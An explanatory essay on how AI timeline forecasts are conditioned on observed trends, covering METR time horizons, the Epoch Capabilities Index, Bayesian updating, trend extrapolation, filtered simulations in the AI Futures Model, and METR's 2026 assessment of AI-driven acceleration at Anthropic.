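# Conditioning AI timeline forecasts on observed capability trends

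## Timelines forecasts and the trends they draw on

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, known as AI timelines, rely heavily on how fast AI has improved so far. Researchers track that improvement through the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and, more recently, the help AI gives to the companies that build it. These measurements alone do not settle when AI will reach a given level. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

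### How to read a forecast

A timelines forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. People tend to quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of the information. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave a forecast for the full automation of coding in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085, which left a 10% chance that full automation would come after 2085 or not at all.

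Lifland's forecast is too wide and lopsided to summarize as "he expects it in 2032." The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which holds 80% of the probability, spans more than 57 years, and the median is only five years after the start of that range. Such forecasts are usually lopsided because there is a limit to how soon something can happen but almost none to how late.

Forecasters also revise their medians. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median was mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They revised their forecasts mainly because AI's performance on coding tasks had improved faster than they expected.

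### What the forecast is a forecast of

A milestone is the capability whose arrival date forecasters are trying to predict. A usable milestone has a definition that lets people tell whether AI has reached it. Three of the AI Futures Project's milestones matter most here.

- Automated Coder (AC): the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is the wording of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's forecast of August 2026.
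- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The definitions of SAR and TED-AI follow *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the November 2026 revision by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. AC and SAR are both defined by what a company would choose if forced to choose. This criterion is clearer than "human-level", though no company is likely to test it by experiment.

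A forecast for one milestone cannot be used as a forecast for another. In November 2026 the revision's authors all thought that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but the probabilities they gave for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires someone to deploy the machines.

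A forecaster with an AC median of 2028 may agree completely with one whose TED-AI median is 2032. Comparing them requires a further forecast of how long AI takes to get from AC to TED-AI. Without it, one can conclude little except that the chance of TED-AI by some date cannot exceed the chance of SAR by that date, if any TED-AI would also qualify as an SAR.

Forecasters still disagree a good deal when they forecast the same milestone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, responded to the November revision by putting the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". This is a real but fairly small disagreement with Lifland and colleagues.

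### Time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

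To estimate how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

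Then the AI has its turn. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each system six times on each task, with a program scoring every run as a success or a failure. AI systems mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to the chance of success p at each human task length t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

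Here α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length t at which log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

As an invented example, if α is 4.14 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes, the 50% horizon is about 120 minutes. The system succeeds on about 77% of half-hour tasks and about 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. Because the horizon depends so much on the required success rate, a forecast that uses time horizons has to state which rate it means.

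A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new contractor than those of an employee who knows the code.

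Put the horizons of successive systems in order of release and a trend appears. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The usual summary of such growth is the doubling time, the time in which a measured quantity doubles:

doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(later value / earlier value)

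An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings. Over 35 months, that is one doubling about every 4.7 months. A calculation from two points is crude, and published figures differ with the period they cover. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. METR released its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, gives the doubling time in that update as roughly 3.6 months, and the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about a working week.

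### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one score per AI system, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates jointly from many benchmarks. A single benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty: old systems score near zero on the hard ones and new systems score near 100% on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by giving each system a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assuming that

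score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that two systems which never sat the same test can still share a scale. The zero and the unit of that scale are arbitrary, and only differences carry meaning. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues took the leading systems to be at 161 points and gaining about 15 a year. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can really capture an AI's abilities. They did find, though, that their score rises roughly in a straight line over time and that it tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85), which is what one would expect if both were picking up the same steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off: the ECI can absorb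 many kinds of benchmark because it has no anchor in human working time, and for the same reason it is harder to interpret.

### Learning from an observation

Conditioning means revising a probability distribution to take account of something observed, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to do it. The probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E equals its probability beforehand, times the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the observation overall:

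P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to AC arriving before 2030, then learns that time horizons doubled every four months over the past year. She thinks such a pace had a 60% chance of occurring if AC is coming before 2030 and a 20% chance if it is not. The overall probability of the observation was 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Her new probability of AC before 2030 is (0.3 × 0.6)/0.32, or about 56%.

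She changed her forecast because of the ratio of 60 to 20. If she had thought fast doubling just as likely in a world where AC arrives in 2060, she should have stayed at 30%, however striking the chart. A trend's value to a forecaster therefore depends on how much more probable it is if the milestone comes early than if it comes late. Forecasters have to estimate those two probabilities, which can't be measured, by judgement or with a model of how the trend and the milestone are related. One such model is the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress in which AI speeds up AI research.

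When the divisor P(E) is small, conditioning multiplies the weight of the few simulated futures that contained the observation. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had to account for an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large. A small P(E) is also a reason to doubt the model that produced it, and the calculation does not account for that doubt.

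When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about AC, the AI Futures Project replied that in expectation it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily go up. It could go up because the forecast has a long right-hand tail. A year of slow progress removes the early dates and shifts probability to the decades after 2040, where it can spread over a much wider range of dates.

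### Conditional on a policy

Forecasters also call a forecast "conditional" when it applies only under an assumption about the future, which is different from conditioning on observed data. The November dates for SAR assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is an assumption about what companies and governments will do. If a slowdown does occur and SAR does not arrive in 2027, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because its condition was not met.

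Turning such a conditional forecast into a forecast of what will actually happen requires factoring in the probability of the policy. Suppose someone gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Readers who treat the 60% as unconditional will overestimate the chance of SAR by that date. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear about which kind of forecast they were making, and that some of them had explicitly been assuming the opposite of what their published notes implied. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts that are explicitly conditional on policy, arguing that a bare 20% chance of some event is of little use to an official who wants to know whether a given action would change it.

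### Four assumptions

Conditioning a timelines forecast on an observed trend is sound only so far as four things hold.

1. The measurements of the trend are accurate. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran, as Lee points out, from 5 hours to 66.
2. The forecaster has chosen the observations fairly and counted each of them once. Kokotajlo grew somewhat more confident in August 2026 because three methods of dating AC gave him nearly the same answer, which is right only to the extent that the three do not lean on the same facts.
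3. The curve keeps its shape. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but the AI Futures Project expects the curve to bend upwards eventually, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.
4. The measured quantity tracks the milestone. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations of the benchmark trend imply.

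## Extending a trend line to a target level

The simplest way to forecast a date from a trend is to assume the trend continues and calculate when it reaches the target level. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project describes starting by extending METR's time-horizon trend exponentially and guessing what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Much of what the model adds for the period before that milestone is meant to correct this first estimate. The group also thinks that forecasts made by extending measured trends have a better historical record than intuition alone.

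### The threshold formula

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, the time it needs to reach a target is the number of doublings left, multiplied by the time each one takes:

arrival date = today + doubling time × log₂(target level / present level)

"Today" means the date to which the present level belongs, usually the release date of the leading system.

An extrapolation can start from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. Reaching it would take 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly 27 months if it doubles every seven. A target of 125 work-years, or 250,000 hours, is about 20,800 times the starting horizon.

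| Target | Doublings away | Arrival at 4 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 125 work-years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | late 2030 | mid-2034 |

Some forecasters give growth as a yearly multiple instead of a doubling time. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons are growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x a year before 2024. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by log₂ of the yearly multiple. Horizons that grow 10x a year therefore double every 3.6 months, and those that grow 3x a year double every 7.6 months.

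### Near targets and distant ones

An error of one month in the doubling time moves the arrival date by one month for every remaining doubling, which is about four months for the work-month target and more than 14 months for the 125-year target. An error in the present level instead shifts every target by the same number of doublings. If Claude Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 6 hours, every target would be one doubling further away.

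The present level is quite uncertain, since METR's interval runs from roughly 5 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR has so few very long tasks. At four months per doubling, the work-month target falls in July 2026 if the present level is at the top of the interval and in October 2027 if it is at the bottom, a difference of about 15 months. Choosing between the two doubling times in the table changes the date by only 11 months. For the 125-year target, the interval still makes a difference of 15 months, but the choice of doubling time makes a difference of 43. Uncertainty about the present level therefore matters a good deal when forecasting next year, but forecasts of the 2030s depend mainly on the doubling time.

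*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* shows that a forecast date can depend more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. At 218 days per doubling, a one-month horizon was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The date would be another 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long, but only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long.

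Errors in the target also have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Setting the target four times too high adds two doublings (log₂ 4 = 2), which delays the forecast by 8 months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. This helps because the horizon chosen to represent a milestone is usually a guess. In early 2026, as the AI Futures Project reported, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. His previous doubling time was 5.5 months, and that reduction brings the forecast forward by 15 months over ten doublings. His median for the Automated Coder comes from a fuller model than this formula, so the effects of the two changes need not add up to the shift he announced.

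### Carrying the uncertainty through

A forecaster who is unsure of all three inputs usually runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster states a probability distribution for each input, then has a computer draw one value from each and calculate the arrival date, repeating this thousands of times. The resulting dates form the forecast. Calculating one date from the three most pessimistic values and another from the three most optimistic would give too wide a range, because all three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

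Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster's 80% ranges are 6 to 24 hours for the present level, 4 to 7 months for the doubling time, and 62,500 to 1,000,000 hours for the target, with errors that are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Combining the extremes of all three would give a range from November 2029 to March 2036. The simulated 80% range is much narrower, from about September 2030 to October 2034, with a median in mid-2032. If she treated the present level and the target as known exactly, the range would run from November 2030 to June 2034. Uncertainty of a factor of two in the present level and a factor of four in the target, in either direction, therefore widens the range by only about half a year in total.

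Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong. METR's horizon estimates for different systems tend to be too high or too low together because they all come from the same tasks, which may be unusually easy or hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one system. They account for these shared errors by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data and refitting the whole trend each time. They drew 10,000 samples, each time resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then individual attempts. Each refitted line has its own slope and level, so any correlation between the two carries over into the forecast.

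The 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, around a central estimate of 207. The band around such a line, extended into the future, is too narrow to represent the range of possible outcomes. It shows how far the fitted line might have moved with a different sample of tasks, attempts or systems, assuming that the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line. Individual systems also scatter around the line. A wider prediction interval can allow for this scatter, but it too assumes that the line stays straight. More data will narrow both intervals even if the trend is about to change.

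*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. A regression on past horizons can't give the probability that this prediction is right, so the forecaster has to estimate it by judgement.

### Month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues applied this method to a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours). They chose a month for two reasons. First, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would outperform humans at tasks such as writing large applications and founding startups. Second, new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires.

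The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though its introduction gives mid-2031 as the end of the range. The interval is narrow because the analysis gave little probability to doubling times much longer than eight months. When the researchers used only systems from 2024 and 2025, the estimate moved to around 2027, possibly late 2026. They had low confidence in this estimate, which rested on seven systems.

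The interval covers the choice of tasks, attempts and systems, errors in the human times, and some options in the curve fitting. It leaves out future changes in the trend and whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say these two factors account for "the majority of our uncertainty". So mid-2028 to mid-2030 is not their 80% range for when such an AI would really arrive.

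Horizons have since grown much faster than the long-run trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Doubling every 207 days from there would give about 10 hours by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra, released that month, reportedly reached about a working week (40 hours) in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. A work-month is two doublings beyond that. AI would reach it around April 2027 at the reported recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or around November 2027 at the old pace of 207 days. Both dates fall before the published interval starts.

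Cotra had a similar experience on a shorter timescale. In January 2026 she used the formula in reverse to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The leading system had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the 2019–2025 pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. She raised this to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of about a working week by November matches her 80th percentile for the end of the year, several weeks early.

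In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues partly anticipated the speed-up. They thought that AI would probably be automating a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the remaining time until horizons reached a month. Horizons are now in the tens of hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such an effect at one company. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders cannot properly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

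An AI that crosses 167 hours on METR's tasks may not have the abilities for which Kwa and colleagues picked that number. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The projected date also depends on which work the present level is measured on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. If the 50% horizon on that work is about three hours, then a one-month horizon (167 hours) is almost six doublings away instead of two, and at four months per doubling the date is around September 2028.

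### A capability score extended to 2028

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best systems were gaining 0.55 points a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The score rises linearly, so three more years of the same growth would bring the leading system to about 4.4 in October 2028.

A score of 4.4 means little to most people, so they converted it into a time horizon. They took the AI systems for which they had both measures, fitted a line to about 60% of them, kept the rest for checking, and got

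time horizon = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58)

in minutes. For GPT-5 the formula gives about three hours, reasonably close to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. For October 2028 the paper reports a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Ho and colleagues do not say whether the 17 weeks are working weeks of 40 hours or calendar weeks of 168. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is closer to 17 calendar weeks (2,856 hours) than to 17 working weeks (680 hours). They probably meant calendar weeks, in which case the forecast is for tasks that would take a person well over a year of ordinary working time. The two readings differ by a factor of about four, or two doublings.

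The interval is probably also too narrow. Its top is 11.5 times its bottom, and uncertainty in the yearly gain alone produces a factor of 11.4 over three years. The interval therefore allows for almost no error in converting scores to horizons. Yet a difference of only 0.19 points doubles the horizon, and the ten best systems at the time were all within about 0.2 points of one another. The conversion also has to hold for horizons hundreds of times longer than those of the systems it was based on. Naam objects specifically to horizons extrapolated from such scores, and thinks they are drifting further from real research work.

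However, the extrapolation has forecast METR's own measurements fairly well so far. Thirteen months of growth at 0.55 points a year takes GPT-5's three hours to about 27 hours. That is short of the reported working week, but much closer to it than the 10 hours from the older trend. The same line reaches a work-month in about August 2027, nearly two years before Kwa and colleagues' central date. Much of that difference arises because Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards in their main analysis, while the slower trend goes back to 2019.

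Ho and colleagues also tested what their method would have predicted in September 2024. The forecast would have been somewhat too low for the following year, probably because companies then began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They deliberately chose the worst moment for the test, but a forecaster at the time could not have known that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. If it doesn't, a single trend line through a score that mixes both kinds of work would overestimate progress in some abilities and underestimate it in others.

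### Extrapolating revenue

The formula works for anything that grows exponentially, including revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends the revenue of the leading AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. That revenue was about $20 billion a year in December 2025 and growing 4.1x a year. Reaching $100 trillion requires growth by a factor of 5,000, or 12.3 doublings at 5.9 months each, which takes six years, to around the end of 2031.

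The post acknowledges that there is something silly about this method, since every earlier technology sector that grew so quickly eventually levelled off. It still gives the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, and so might not run out of customers in the same way. Another attraction of revenue is that, unlike a benchmark score, it shows that someone has paid for the work.

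They give it only limited weight because revenue trends change all the time, and they would rather forecast what causes those changes. It is also unclear how much revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. The unstable growth rate is a much bigger problem than the uncertain target. Lowering the target to $25 trillion brings the date forward by only a year. But three months after the post, the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, and if the whole sector did the same, it would reach $100 trillion in the second half of 2029. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would get there in 2038.

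## Keeping only the simulated futures that match the data

A forecaster can also start with many possible futures and set aside the ones that recent data contradict. People often do this without a computer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, described one such revision in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He had thought it plausible that AI would progress very fast in 2025, with the leading systems reaching 50% horizons of about eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short, so he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within the next few years.

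He thought it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and even if it did, he doubted that full automation would follow by then. If full automation did arrive before 2028, he thought it would probably involve a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

The same data gave Greenblatt a reason to assign a higher probability to full automation by 2033, because horizons had been doubling fairly quickly and he could now put more trust in that pace. He found this argument reasonable but thought the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

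In 2026 Greenblatt revised his forecast back toward faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) describes two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, that did much better than he expected. He changed his forecast only a little in response, since a few models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, even though he had already seen the other two. He could revise back toward the fast futures because he had earlier made them less probable instead of permanently discarding them.

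### How filtering works

Filtering does the same thing with a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster needs a model that simulates both the quantity that people have since measured and the date of the milestone. She runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, or parameters, then discards the runs in which the simulated quantity does not match the measured one. The milestone dates in the remaining runs form the new forecast.

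This procedure, which statisticians call rejection sampling, applies Bayes' rule by counting runs. The more often a kind of future produces the observation, the larger the share of its runs that remain. When new data arrive, the forecaster should return to the complete set of runs and filter on the old and new data together.

The forecaster has to decide what counts as a match, because almost no run will hit a measured value exactly. A narrow tolerance leaves too few runs, and a wide one includes runs that barely resemble the real world. A better method is to keep every run and weight it by how probable the measurement would be if that run were true. A run that is slightly off then loses a little weight, depending on how accurate the measurement is.

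Suppose a forecaster simulates 10,000 futures, of which 50% are slow, 35% medium and 15% fast. By late 2026, AI has sped up its own development a great deal in 1% of the slow futures, 4% of the medium ones and 20% of the fast ones. An evaluator then reports a speed-up of that size.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at the start | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs that show the speed-up | 50 | 140 | 300 |
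| Share of the surviving runs | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Surviving runs if false readings are possible | 300 | 315 | 375 |
| Share of the surviving runs | 30% | 32% | 38% |

The last two rows assume that the evaluator may report a speed-up that did not happen, which adds five percentage points to the chance of a reported speed-up in every kind of future. That is five times the chance that a slow future would really produce the speed-up, so most of the slow runs that remain are now false alarms.

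Suppose also that the milestone arrives before 2028 in 2% of slow futures, 10% of medium ones and 60% of fast ones. The forecaster began with a 13.5% chance of an arrival before 2028. She should raise this to 40% if she trusts the report completely, but only to 27% if she allows for false readings. The chance of error matters most when the model makes the observation improbable, because false readings then account for a larger share of the simulated futures that match the report.

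If there had been no speed-up and no chance of a false reading, her forecast would have moved only from 13.5% to about 12%. She thought a speed-up had less than a 5% chance overall, so she would have learned very little from its absence. Greenblatt learned more from the absence of fast progress in 2025 because he had considered fast progress quite likely.

### The AI Futures Model

The central quantity in the AI Futures Model is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling either one has the same effect in the model.

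*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI automates research taste (the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from their results), which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, called the intelligence explosion, automated researchers keep improving AI until it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

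The same feedback loop runs through all three stages. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and gives it better research taste. Better coding gets experiments running sooner, and better taste helps researchers learn more from each one. Software efficiency then grows faster, which raises effective compute again. But experiments also need computing power, which AI coders cannot supply by writing more code, and improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress keeps speeding up in a given run depends on how strong these obstacles are relative to the loop.

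Nobody knows how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The first version of the model estimated this from time horizons. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help. A rise from 1.5x to 2x is therefore one doubling, from 0.5 to 1.

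Each run of the model produces a date for SAR and an AI-attributable acceleration for every month, so runs can be filtered by their acceleration. The model's authors had also become more cautious about this acceleration. In the December 2025 version, full automation of coding arrives about three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because they had come to expect less help from AI before that point.

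### METR's study of Anthropic

METR supplied the observation on 5 November 2026, when it published its assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to their description, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in different parts of training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, records of how much code people and AI had produced, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

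METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything would soon hinder further acceleration. To answer the first question, it relied partly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

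This result depends on a few unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. In its technical document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7x without including the newest of the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

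Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

Attributing the speed-up to AI was harder than measuring it, because METR could not rerun Anthropic's year without AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

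The surveys are weak evidence. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

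METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. For instance, if the earlier rate was a quarter below the company's normal one, a measured doubling of the rate is really an acceleration of 1.5x. The estimate would be too low if AI's growing share of research work is already speeding up progress further.

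Outsiders have limited means of choosing between these possibilities because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publicly explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

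Many people who follow the subject closely had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have known better, since six weeks earlier Anthropic's document for Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

### From 2x to 1.7x

The AI Futures Model needs the part of the acceleration that AI caused, so METR's figure of about 2x is too large to use directly. Lifland and colleagues put the AI-attributable part at 1.7x. Simple ways of combining METR's numbers give much the same answer. Taking 80% of the increase above the old pace gives 1.8x if the total is 2x, and 1.72x if it is the 1.9x from the AECI. Taking 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x. (The 1.7x in Anthropic's Haiku document is a different quantity, the total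 speed-up from all causes, and matches only by coincidence.)

The uncertainty in METR's numbers affects the result much more than the method of calculation does. Applying the same 80% to METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.2x to 2.5x. The 80% is also a guess. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.4x or 1.5x, depending on the method.

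Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall AI progress by 1.7x is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7x as productive. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with surveys in which staff say they are 12 times as productive. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of AI progress comes from growing computing power, which AI has not affected, and half from better software. For overall progress to be 1.7x as fast, software progress must then be 2.4x as fast. If software research also depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that its output grows with the square root of each, labour must become about 5.8 times as productive. On these assumptions the staff's estimate would still be too high, but by a factor of two instead of seven.

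### The filtered forecast

Lifland and colleagues published their filtered forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They did not change the model or its parameter distributions, and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in these runs was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

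In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The authors give this as one reason why the filtered model reaches SAR sooner than their simple extrapolation of research taste, which puts it in July or September 2027. The other reason is that the model includes the further speed-up from automation.

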